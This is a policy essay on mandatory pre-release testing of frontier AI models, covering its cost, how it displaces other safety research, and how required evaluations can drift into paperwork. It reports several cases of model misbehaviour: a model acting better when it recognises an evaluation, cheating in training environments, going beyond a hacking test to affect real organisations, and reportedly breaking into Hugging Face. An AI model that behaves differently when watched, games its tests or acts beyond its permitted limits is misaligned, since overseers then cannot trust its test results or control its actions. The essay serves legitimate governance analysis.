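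The strictness of a test matters as well as its speed. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) worked out how much evidence a regulator should demand before approving a drug. They weighed the harm of approving a bad drug against the harm of rejecting a good one, using data on the death and disability each disease causes. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few treatments, the best standard by this measure allowed a 23.9% to 27.8% chance. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was stricter than the usual one, at 1.2% to 1.5%.

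Applied to AI, the principle means that an evaluator should demand more evidence for a model that could do great harm and adds little to what people already have, and less for one that offers a large benefit at small risk. But Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat could calculate their standards because a clinical trial has known error rates. Evaluators of frontier models don't know how often their tests miss a dangerous model or fail a safe one, so they can't yet say which standard is best.

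A test before release may also fail to find the harm. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that testing in advance suits drugs because they work in much the same way in a trial as they do afterwards, but people may respond to an AI system in ways that a trial doesn't reveal. In his example, AI in schools may discourage students at first by making assessment harder but later give them new ways to learn, so a short trial might lead a regulator to block it by mistake. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a trial but change people's behavior once everyone used it.

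This is a strong objection to testing in advance for effects on education or public debate, but a weaker one to testing for the dangers that most proposals name. Testers can learn a good deal in a laboratory about whether a model can write a working cyberattack, though they may still miss an ability or misjudge how criminals would use it.

### Adopting now or waiting

Economists have also studied whether society should adopt a promising but possibly dangerous technology at once or wait to learn more. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, and if it does, some of the sectors that switched will be unable to switch back.

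A sector should then switch only when the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely one becomes. The best policy therefore starts with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and speeds up as confidence grows. Companies left to themselves would go too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

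Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, does damage worth one to five times what a sector produces, and leaves half of the sectors using the technology unable to go back. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because its damage would grow with its abilities, and because a few years' delay matters less when the future gains are larger.

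These results give little support to a 30-day test, though they can look like strong support for holding models back. In this example, society learns only from time passing without a disaster. Ten quiet years reduce the chance of a disaster from 20% to about 13%, while one quiet month reduces it only to about 19.93%. Society would learn almost nothing from a month's wait unless somebody used the month to run a test much more informative than waiting.

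Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same rate no matter how many people use the technology. They call this a simplification and acknowledge that early use could help people discover misuses. Gans built his model around that possibility. He calls their version "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover harm only through real use, and discover it sooner when use is wider.

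In a numerical version of his model, using a technology for one period brings a benefit of 1 if it is harmless, but a net loss of 3 if it is harmful. Without any chance to learn, society should adopt it only if the probability of harm is below 25%. Now suppose that a full period of use reveals any harm, that society can then stop, and that a benefit in the next period is worth 0.9 of one today. At a 35% probability of harm, the first period brings an expected loss of 0.4. But there is a 65% chance that the technology proves harmless and brings a further benefit worth 0.9, for an expected gain of 0.585. Trying it is therefore worthwhile, and remains so up to a probability of about 39%. (The 2024 draft prints a minus sign where its formula for this limit needs a plus, but the argument doesn't depend on it.)

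The result changes when society can't go back. Gans compares how much AI people should adopt in the first period when they can learn about harm with how much they should adopt when they can't:

| How people discover harm | If they can stop using AI | If they can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Through real use | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if AI looks worthwhile at the outset; perhaps faster if it doesn't |
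| In a laboratory | No change | Adopt more slowly if AI looks worthwhile at the outset; otherwise no change |

Someone who thinks AI is probably worthwhile but can't reverse the decision to adopt it should hold back a little in case bad news arrives. A limited trial may be worth the risk for someone who thinks AI probably isn't worthwhile, because they would otherwise never adopt it.

Frontier models differ in whether their developers can withdraw them after release. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 as soon as the government's order took effect, because the model ran on computers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. Developers can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, which strengthens the case for testing these models before release.

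Being able to withdraw a model also doesn't help much if its first serious misuse is a catastrophe. Suppose that in Gans's model the damage was 1,000 times the benefit. Society should then adopt the technology only if the probability of harm was below 0.1%. If use would reveal the harm, that limit would rise only to about 0.19%. Gans is mainly concerned with familiar harms, such as lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, where society can often risk finding out by experience.

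A limited release combines both ways of learning. During the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI wanted to see whether its safeguards stopped misuse and still let legitimate users work. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a related policy, in which regulators allow a new technology in safer sectors and keep it out of the most dangerous ones until they know more. Users would lose less under either approach than if a model were held back from everyone. But a few trusted partners are unlikely to attack anyone, so a preview reveals more about errors and false alarms than about how criminals would use the model.

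*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) studies what a government should require when developers can test for harm before a full release. Gans describes this as "beta testing", which can reveal harm without general adoption, and whose cost developers can limit by involving as few people as possible. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* finds that neither government approval nor mandatory testing is enough to produce the best outcome for society, probably because both apply to existing systems and do little to influence how risky a system the developer chooses to build.

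They find that when testing is cheap, mandatory testing comes close to the best outcome if developers are also liable for the harm their systems do, even if the developers can't pay for all of it. This depends on testing being cheap, and a delay that costs $20 million a day could make even an inexpensive test costly. Combining testing with liability also conflicts with Ball's original plan for private auditors, which would protect certified developers from some lawsuits and so weaken the liability that makes the testing effective.

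## Whether evaluations take researchers from other safety work

Even a test that costs little and causes no delay can reduce other safety work if the people who run it would otherwise have been making models safer. Someone who can uncover a model's hidden abilities could probably also study why models deceive people, or build a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. If such people are scarce and a law requires more testing, developers may move them from research to testing. But developers can also hire more people, in which case the law increases the total amount of safety work.

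### How much displacement would be too much

Suppose a new rule obliges a developer to put 20 people on testing. It hires 12 and moves the other 8 from other safety research. It gains 20 people's worth of testing and loses 8 people's worth of research. If everyone works the same hours, the rule reduces safety only if an hour of the lost research was worth more than 20 ÷ 8, or 2.5, hours of testing. The break-even point depends heavily on hiring:

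| New hires | Moved from other safety work | Hours of testing that an hour of research must outweigh |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1 |
| 8 | 12 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 4 | 5 |

The table assumes that the new hires weren't already doing safety work elsewhere. If 5 of the 12 came from other companies' safety teams or from nonprofits, evaluations have taken 13 researchers from other safety work across the field, and the break-even point falls from 2.5 to about 1.5. A developer that counted only its own staff would miss this. New hires may also be less productive at first. If they are half as productive as the 8 veterans, the developer gets only 14 people's worth of testing, and the break-even point falls from 2.5 to 1.75.

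The value of the lost research also depends on which researchers move to evaluations. Managers who could choose freely would pick people whose current projects matter least, so the lost research might be less valuable than average. But testing for deception requires people who understand it, and their research may be the most valuable in the company.

Testing also depends on other research, which a simple ratio leaves out. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognize some of Anthropic's alignment evaluations as tests. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, then altered the internals of a test model to make it act as if nobody were evaluating it, and it behaved worse. If a rule had moved those researchers to routine testing, Anthropic might have known less about how far to trust its own results.

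The 12 new salaries, about $4.2 million a year at IFP's rate, belong in the price of testing.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

In the month before it released Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from "various teams" to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. These people built safeguards rather than evaluating them, although testers would later try to get past their work. Anthropic doesn't say how many people moved or which teams they left. If they came from product teams, the move added to safety work, but if they came from alignment research, it replaced one kind of safety work with another. The move shows that a company can reassign people quickly, but no law required it, so it doesn't show that a mandate would have the same effect.

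When the government lifted its controls on Fable 5, Anthropic promised that its technical staff would work alongside government evaluators before a release. It also promised new teams for research that the government considers a priority, and a large amount of computing for government testing and research. Like METR's free computing credits, this help wouldn't appear in an evaluator's budget. But Anthropic offered it voluntarily, so a law that required the same help would take nothing further from the company's other work, though it might take something from the work of a competitor that had promised less.

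System cards, the reports that developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks, also take time. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's often run to hundreds of pages and require "substantial pre-release effort". He said the company could have spent that effort pursuing commercial advantage, and didn't mention other safety work. If he is right, the cards reduce Anthropic's profit somewhat but displace little safety research. But a chief executive has reason to describe them that way, and the people best able to write about a model's tendency to deceive are probably the researchers who study it. California and New York already require system cards, as Anthropic pointed out when it proposed federal rules in June, so a federal law requiring the same would add little work.

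Holden Karnofsky led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary plan for handling dangerous abilities. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argued more directly that such policies can require a lot of work for a modest gain in safety. He wrote that the employees who care most about safety often do that work and "risk being diverted from what should be their top priorities".

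Karnofsky's best example is from computer security. The old policy led Anthropic to concentrate on preventing the theft of its models' weights, particularly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. Nobody had to change jobs for that to happen, so a count of security staff would not have revealed any displacement. The count might even have risen, since he also credits the policy with building up the company's security capacity.

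Karnofsky was discussing safeguards, security and reporting as well as evaluation, under a policy that Anthropic had imposed on itself. He had also been pushing for a more flexible policy for about a year. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company justified the rewrite mainly by pointing to competition, arguing that if it slowed down to add protections while others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead. The rewrite therefore shouldn't be cited as proof that testing had overwhelmed the safety staff.

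Karnofsky also describes a case in which a policy increased safety work. Anthropic's researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it harder to get around a model's safeguards, largely because the policy put pressure on them. Deploying the filters took help from people across the company, many of whom were busy with other priorities. He believes Anthropic would not have protected its models so well without something like the policy, though he isn't sure the goal deserved all the effort it received. Some of that effort would probably have gone into commercial work otherwise, so this case is closer to the 12 new hires in the example than to the 8 transfers.

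### Research that begins with a test

Some safety researchers think evaluations have taken up too much of their field's talent. Whether they are right depends on what the evaluators would have done instead. Someone who joins an evaluation group straight from university hasn't left a safety project to do so. Someone who would otherwise have lobbied for a slowdown has given up safety work, but a count of research papers wouldn't include it.

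*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues more harshly that outside evaluators' work is worth little until governments ban dangerous capabilities, because a developer can ignore a bad result. The author knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked, postponed or constrained before release. A government review has since delayed GPT-5.6. But the author has a point about incentives, because an hour of testing is usually worth more when somebody can act on the result. A rule that requires extensive testing and lets developers ignore the findings is therefore more likely to displace research worth more than the tests.

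An evaluation result that nobody enforces can still be valuable if it leads researchers to a real fault. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's alignment team then studied those runs to find out what had gone wrong with the model's behavior.

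The alignment team's time on those runs could count as a loss or a benefit. The evaluation took researchers away from their other work, but it gave them a fault to work on that had already affected real people. It seems fairer to call this a benefit, because alignment research exists to prevent models from acting outside the limits people set for them. However, some of the harm from the test fell on outsiders. The test was also voluntary, so it supports a legal requirement only indirectly, though it is evidence for testing.

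Amodei describes an earlier fault that researchers found and fixed. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat in training environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated anyway, then began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. Researchers solved the problem by changing the instructions to invite cheating, which they said would help them understand the environments. They could hardly have found such an odd remedy without first seeing the behavior.

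Mayne writes in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that good evaluations justify shifting resources and bad ones misallocate them. For example, researchers who read too much into a contrived test might conclude that models often scheme in ordinary use, and neglect a more serious problem. Mayne also considers the reply that alarming demonstrations attract enough new money and talent to make up for the distortion. That would mean more hires and fewer transfers from other safety work. But the new people might all work on the exaggerated problem, and donors who later felt misled might stop giving.

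Even a careful test may leave researchers unsure what to do next. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that more than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Such a trial is worth running when so much is at stake, but the hours researchers spend on it are less useful than hours spent on a test that settles the question.

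### Are there enough evaluators?

Recent proposals would require many more evaluators. Amodei had already proposed third-party testing, and in November he also called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Anthropic has begun working with some, and the accord that AI executives signed with the president in September encourages similar steps across the industry.

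The organizations that would employ these people are mostly new or don't exist yet. In its June critique of OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology found that most of what such a system would need, including the institutions that would assess models, had yet to be built. Brundage and colleagues say that increasing the number of auditors quickly without lowering quality is among the most urgent challenges. They want auditors who are experts in evaluation, safety, security and governance. Since few individuals know all four subjects, they suggest that auditing organizations could subcontract or work together.

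Hiring twice as many evaluators may not produce twice as much useful evaluation. *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, from 2024, describes evaluation as research that is unusually easy to start but hard to do well. As in other sciences, a few evaluations are likely to be far more useful than the rest. If so, a law that creates a hundred jobs for evaluators could draw a handful of excellent researchers out of other work and fill the remaining posts with people who add little. But one of those excellent researchers might do more good by designing a test that every developer uses than by continuing a private project.

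Independence requirements make suitable people even scarcer. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic wants outside reviewers with no connection that could look like a conflict of interest, which is difficult because many of its employees share social circles with AI safety researchers and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors, which would shrink the pool further, at least at first. This wouldn't necessarily reduce safety work overall, because someone who can't audit for a year can still do research.

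Outside testers have complained about getting only days with a new model. More staff wouldn't give them more access, so these complaints aren't evidence of a shortage of evaluators, but short testing periods do make staffing harder. If a test takes 60 person-days, three people can finish it in 20 working days, while a five-day window requires 12 people. All 12 have to interrupt other work and be available when the model arrives, which may be at short notice. A longer window would therefore disrupt other research less, although it might make users wait longer for the model.

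### The American request to go first

Governments want access to the same models. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time an Anthropic model had gone through pre-release evaluation without the institute. On September 22, the two companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the institute reportedly hadn't been able to test either (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

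A senior administration official told Politico that the aim of this was to secure American systems before the models went to partners, although it looks like competition for scarce evaluators. The two governments employ their own testers, and both teams can use a model at the same time. However, the developer's staff may have to support both.

The request did risk wasting evaluators' time, though. Bloomberg calls the British institute the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, so the White House was asking one of the strongest teams to wait. If a developer released a model in the meantime, the institute's testers would lose the chance to find faults before customers had the model. By October 11 the administration had reversed its position and American developers could again give the institute early access, according to a Telegraph report described in The Straits Times' *US reverses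 course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

If governments routinely took turns, two 30-day reviews would take 60 days instead of 30. If both governments ran the same tests, they would also need twice as many evaluators. They could save time and staff by dividing the work, with one testing for cyberattacks and the other for biological weapons, but each would then have to trust the other's results.

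### How much testing AI can do

AI already does part of the work of evaluation, such as OpenAI's automated attacks on GPT-5.6's safeguards and the grading of PaperBench. Much of the rest of an evaluator's job is programming, which AI can increasingly do. Amodei wrote in January that AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, and that some of the strongest engineers he had met were leaving almost all of their coding to it. AI can probably write much of the code for evaluations too.

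Brundage and colleagues recommend automating audits wherever feasible, partly because an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its systems. No team could repeat a full audit every week, but software could continuously check for some of those changes and alert the auditors when an earlier conclusion no longer held.

People still have a lot to do after the software finishes. In the British test, the model attempted the hacking task by itself 43 times. Anthropic's alignment team then had to work out why it had gone too far in nine of the runs, and an independent report came out alongside the company's own. Cheaper runs could increase the demand for skilled people, because more runs will produce more strange results to explain.

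Evaluators also need some protection against faults that the testing model and the tested model share. Amodei raises this problem for using AI systems to keep each other in check. He argues that developers across the industry train their models in broadly similar ways, so the models may fail in similar ways. A model that grades another for deception could miss the same signs that its developers missed in training it.

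Automation reduces the loss of research only if it speeds up testing more than it speeds up the research that testing displaces. In the earlier example, suppose AI lets 10 people do the testing that used to take 20. If the developer still hires 60% of its testers and moves the rest from research, it moves 4 researchers instead of 8, and an hour of research would have to be worth more than 5 of the original testing hours for the rule to reduce safety. But if AI also makes researchers twice as productive, those 4 would have accomplished as much as 8 did before, and the break-even point returns to 2.5 hours.

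### Measuring displacement

Neither Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 transfers nor Karnofsky's essay breaks down how staff spent their time. To measure how much evaluations displace other safety work, a developer would need to record how many hours its safety staff spent on evaluation, safeguards and other research, from several months before a new rule to at least a year after it. It should also separate hours spent building reusable tests from those spent running them and writing up the results, and note how much of the work AI agents did.

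Hours alone wouldn't show whether new evaluators had left other safety work. The developer would also have to record each person's previous job and whether the old employer filled the vacancy. A list of postponed projects would help too, because delaying a study by two weeks matters much less than abandoning it.

Researchers would also need to compare the covered company with a developer that the rule didn't cover. Suppose safety research at the covered company fell from 1,000 hours a week to 950, while at a similar company outside the rule it rose from 1,000 to 1,100. The rule may have reduced research at the covered company by 150 hours a week, not 50. But if the second company grew by hiring researchers away from the first, some of those hours only moved between companies, and 150 would overstate the loss to the field.

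A regulator could ask for most of these figures along with the test results. Developers that disliked the rule would have a reason to exaggerate the hours they spent complying, so weekly staff records would be more reliable than a later company estimate.

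## Whether required evaluations turn into paperwork

Staff records can show how many hours went into evaluations, but not whether the evaluations still found anything. A required test can keep its budget and staff while its results reveal less and less about danger. This compliance drift happens in three ways: developers raise a model's score without making the model safer, testers measure what is easy to document, or lawmakers write a testing method into a rule that stays in force after the method is out of date.

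### Goodhart's law and the audit society

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government uses them to steer the economy. People now apply this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to any measure that becomes a target. Exam results are a fair guide to a school's teaching until its funding depends on them, and then they also reflect how well teachers coach pupils for the exam.

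Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described a different problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can rarely inspect everything an organization does, so they inspect its procedures and records instead, and the organization learns to produce what they can check. Even if nobody cheats, the paperwork can become separate from the real work and leave it unchanged, which Power calls decoupling. It can also displace the real work, because people drop activities that leave no record, which he calls colonization.

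Some drift toward paperwork is tolerable. In the earlier invented example, a test that caught 80% of dangerous models was worth $4.86 million per model. With the other figures unchanged, the test would pay for itself if it caught more than about 30% of them.

That calculation assumes that nobody relies on a passing result. If the test catches 40% of dangerous models, it is worth $940,000 per model tested. But suppose banks and hospitals relax their own precautions when they see the certificate, and the dangerous models that the test misses do 25% more damage as a result. The extra damage would average $1.5 million per model tested, which is more than the test is worth, so everyone would be better off without it.

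### Better scores without safer models

Volkswagen is the best-known case of a company passing a required test without meeting the test's purpose. From the 2009 to the 2015 model years, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test. The test followed a published schedule of speeds in a laboratory, so the software could identify it from clues such as the steering wheel not moving. The pollution controls worked fully during the test and much less on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, according to the Environmental Protection Agency.

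Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments, on a grant of about $50,000. Two Volkswagens emitted 5 to 35 times the limit, while a BMW mostly met it, which suggests that the rule hadn't become mere paperwork for every manufacturer. Regulators' power to withhold approval also helped, since Volkswagen admitted to the software in 2015 only after they made clear that they wouldn't certify its next year's diesels without an explanation.

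The comparison with AI is imperfect because Volkswagen's engineers planned the deception. A model may behave better during a test without anyone intending it, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have when it recognized some of Anthropic's evaluations as tests. Heavy fines might deter a company from writing cheating software, but they can't deter model behavior the company doesn't know about.

Developers can also improve scores in more ordinary ways. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bench-2-CoP* that OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on data from two mathematics benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They also cite research on "safetywashing", which found that models often score higher on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. A developer could therefore report progress on safety without doing any safety work.

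It may not even have to change the model. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models 220 questions in two formats, multiple-choice and open-ended. The share of safe or correct answers depended on the format:

| What the questions test | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Repeating common falsehoods | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Flattering the user's opinions | 33.7% | 53.3% |
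| General knowledge (not a safety test) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

A fifth set, of only ten factual questions, showed no clear difference. On the flattery questions, the format changed which model looked safer. In multiple-choice form, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.1%. In open-ended form, Opus scored 75.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%. If a law had set the pass mark at 50%, Opus would have failed the multiple-choice version and passed the open-ended one.

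The two formats were also scored differently, with a program extracting the multiple-choice answers and another AI model judging the open-ended ones, so the gaps don't show that either format made the models behave more safely. This doesn't solve the problem for a regulator, since somebody has to choose the scoring as well as the format. In a related check, Gringras found that counting refusals by keyword, instead of using an AI judge, would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings.

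Gringras didn't find anyone exploiting these choices, and the questions were about bias and flattery, not weapons. But if a law sets a pass mark without specifying the method, anyone who wants a good score can choose a method that makes one more likely. Specifying the method in the law would prevent this, but the method could become outdated.

### What is easy to document

The code of practice for the EU's AI Act lists 13 capabilities and 9 behavioral tendencies that are relevant to the most serious risks. To measure how well public benchmarks cover that list, Prandi and colleagues took six benchmarks containing 194,955 questions and had an AI model label each question with the capabilities and tendencies it tested. They checked these labels against experts' labels on a sample of 597 questions. The model's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where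 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

More than 100,000 questions concerned hallucination, the tendency to state falsehoods as fact. Only 31 tested the ability to carry out cyberattacks, 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 5 tested autonomy. Five categories had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion with other AI systems, and conflict with them.

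Some of the larger numbers also overstate how thoroughly a risk is tested. Almost 89,000 of the hallucination questions came from one general knowledge exam, and were included because any wrong factual answer counted as a hallucination. Most of the 813 questions about misalignment with human values asked about ethical theories from philosophy courses, which a model can answer correctly and still deceive its user.

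The choice of benchmarks accounts for part of the gap, however. Prandi and colleagues left out SecureBio, a biosecurity test, although their own review found that both OpenAI and Anthropic used it. They also acknowledge that developers commission confidential evaluations from groups such as METR and Apollo Research. So they haven't shown that developers neglect weapons and hacking. But by their count, a developer that ran popular public tests could truthfully report asking its model almost 200,000 questions, of which at most 48 concerned cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Power's account would lead us to expect such reports, because benchmark scores are cheap to produce and easy for an auditor to check.

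Firms can also satisfy a law while avoiding the duties it was meant to impose. Yew and colleagues call this "avoision", which falls between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. They describe how a firm might escape the AI Act's scope, claim one of its exemptions or move into a category with lighter duties. For example, it might have a person nominally review an AI system's advice and then argue that the system isn't autonomous enough to count as AI under the Act. The risk might hardly change, since people tend to rely too much on such advice.

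A frontier developer could try something similar with the training-compute threshold that helps determine which models face the strictest EU duties. Yew and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this threshold a gameable proxy for risk. Their examples are best read as predictions, because when they wrote in 2025 they had found little documented avoision of the Act and drew much of their support from other fields. One of their precedents is Japan's use of a scientific exemption from whaling limits to kill about 330 whales a year.

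### When a rule outlives its method

FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules (the software or hardware that encrypts data), shows what can happen when a certificate depends on a slow process. Federal agencies that use these modules to protect sensitive information must choose certified ones. An accredited laboratory tests each module, and a program run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Canadian counterpart reviews the results. The certificate covers a particular version of the module.

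OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, released version 3.1.2 in August 2023. Its cryptographic module received a certificate about 19 months later, in March 2025, the same month ordinary support for the 3.1 series ended. Users could combine the certified module with a newer version of the rest of the library. But if the module itself has a flaw, the certificate doesn't cover the patched version. NIST has acknowledged that agencies can have to choose between a prompt repair and a valid certificate. It has a faster procedure for security fixes, but that also takes time.

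A certificate doesn't guarantee sound encryption either. In *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards* (2013), Daniel Bernstein and six colleagues broke 184 of the more than two million keys they examined from Taiwan's national identity cards, which had been advertised as certified under FIPS 140. The standard produces a great deal of paperwork, but its testing also finds real faults. In an early NIST survey of 164 modules, laboratories found security flaws in almost half and documentation errors in 96%.

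A certificate tied to an exact version could be worse for AI, since developers often change their models and filters. If a law had required approval for every change, Anthropic might have had to wait before adding the filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting developers strengthen safeguards and report the change afterwards. But they would still have to update the tests, probably more often than for encryption, where engineers can check a module against an exact specification.

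In California, even a definition can be slow to change. Under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, the Department of Technology recommends new definitions, but the Legislature must adopt them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general update them directly. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that new California laws usually take effect the following January and that an urgent bill needs a two-thirds vote. A frontier model could be released and replaced before lawmakers decide whether the definition covers it.

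### California's first year

SB 53 largely avoids requiring outdated tests because it doesn't prescribe any. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. Before it took effect, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Bloomberg Law (*AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law*, 2025) that the companies it covered were "basically already doing these things". If so, the law adds little to their costs or their testing.

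*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes the idea behind California's law. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. A year after the law passed, Singer and colleagues concluded that California still had to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. They call the law a critical first step and wrote mainly to guide its implementation. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives incident reports, which gives them inside knowledge and also an interest in how the law turns out.

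There is little public data on results so far. California won't begin publishing yearly totals of reported incidents until 2027, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The clearest evidence from the first year is a dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which Nolan (2026) describes in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

OpenAI released the model in February and rated its cybersecurity risk as "high", the first time one of its models had reached that level. The company's framework called for special safeguards at that level, in case a model deceived people or hid its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It believed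 the model couldn't do this, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability and was relying on proxy tests. The attorney general's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating.

Whoever was right, the dispute was over the meaning of a document that OpenAI had written. A law that holds companies to their own promises gives them a reason to make vague ones. The maximum fine, $1 million per violation, is also less than some thorough evaluations cost. But the law had some benefit, because the framework was public and binding, so outsiders could compare it with what OpenAI did and ask the state to act. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment.

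Outsiders know even less about models that companies use only internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that SB 53 and New York's similar law give developers considerable discretion over what to include in reports on those models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a developer could understate the risks if nobody outside can check, but argues that the incentive to mislead is weak because a written report can be used against the company later. That argument is strongest when a problem eventually comes to light.

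California has since passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. In November, state officials recommended that the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and release (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). That would make it harder for companies to pass by writing undemanding plans. It would also make the state responsible for keeping its standards current, which it mostly isn't under SB 53.

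### Changing the tests and keeping them secret

The simplest way to fix an outdated or overfamiliar test is to replace it. Suppose developers learn a test so well that its catch rate falls from 80% to 60% in a year. In the invented example, those 20 points are worth $1.96 million per model, or about $39 million a year if officials test twenty models. A new test that restored the old catch rate would be worthwhile if it cost less than that. But results from different tests are hard to compare, so officials might not know whether a new model was more dangerous or had only faced harder questions.

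Secret questions are harder to train on, but they are also hard to keep secret, because a developer could record them when the model runs on its computers. Evaluators could run the model on computers they control, but then the developer would have to trust them with its weights. Secrecy also prevents independent researchers from finding mistakes in the test, and a company that fails may not be able to tell whether the result was fair. A reasonable compromise is to publish the subjects and scoring rules, but release the questions only after they have been replaced.

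Gringras's results suggest another remedy, which is to test a model in each setup that customers will use. In his main experiment, six models gave 60,112 scored answers, either directly or through one of three scaffolds, which are programs that organize a model's work. One scaffold split each question among several copies of the model, and measured safety fell by 7.3 percentage points, a drop that a test of the model alone would have missed. The scaffold had usually left out the multiple-choice options when passing on the work. When Gringras restored the options in a smaller trial, four of five models recovered 40% to 91% of what they had lost.

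Testing every setup multiplies the cost. Eight repetitions of the agent leaderboard's tests cost about $36,000 per model, so testing four setups would cost about $144,000. A frontier developer can afford that, but repeating a study with hundreds of human participants for each setup would be a heavy expense.

Realistic tests can also be less precise. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU began testing the emissions of new car types on the road in 2017. At first it let them emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, partly because portable instruments are less accurate and partly to give manufacturers time to adapt. An AI regulator that used unpredictable, realistic tests might similarly have to set a more lenient pass mark or accept more false alarms.

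### Embedded evaluators and incident reports

Embedded evaluators could make a flattering score harder to produce. With nearly the same access as employees, they could find out whether a developer had tried ten formats and reported the best. They could also examine unfinished models and ask questions that no standard includes. Amodei lists them as one of five elements in his proposed legislation, alongside risk assessments, outside testing and audits, limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to control the pace of development.

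Ten evaluators at each of five companies would cost about $17.5 million a year at IFP's rate. The shortage of evaluators and the risk to their independence matter more than the money. An evaluator who spends two years in a company's offices may come to share its assumptions or hope to work there. Rotating evaluators would reduce that risk, but each newcomer would need months to learn how the company works. Lawmakers could also undermine embedded evaluation by making evaluators complete a long standard checklist, which would bring back the paperwork Power described. Embedded evaluation is new and doesn't have much of a record.

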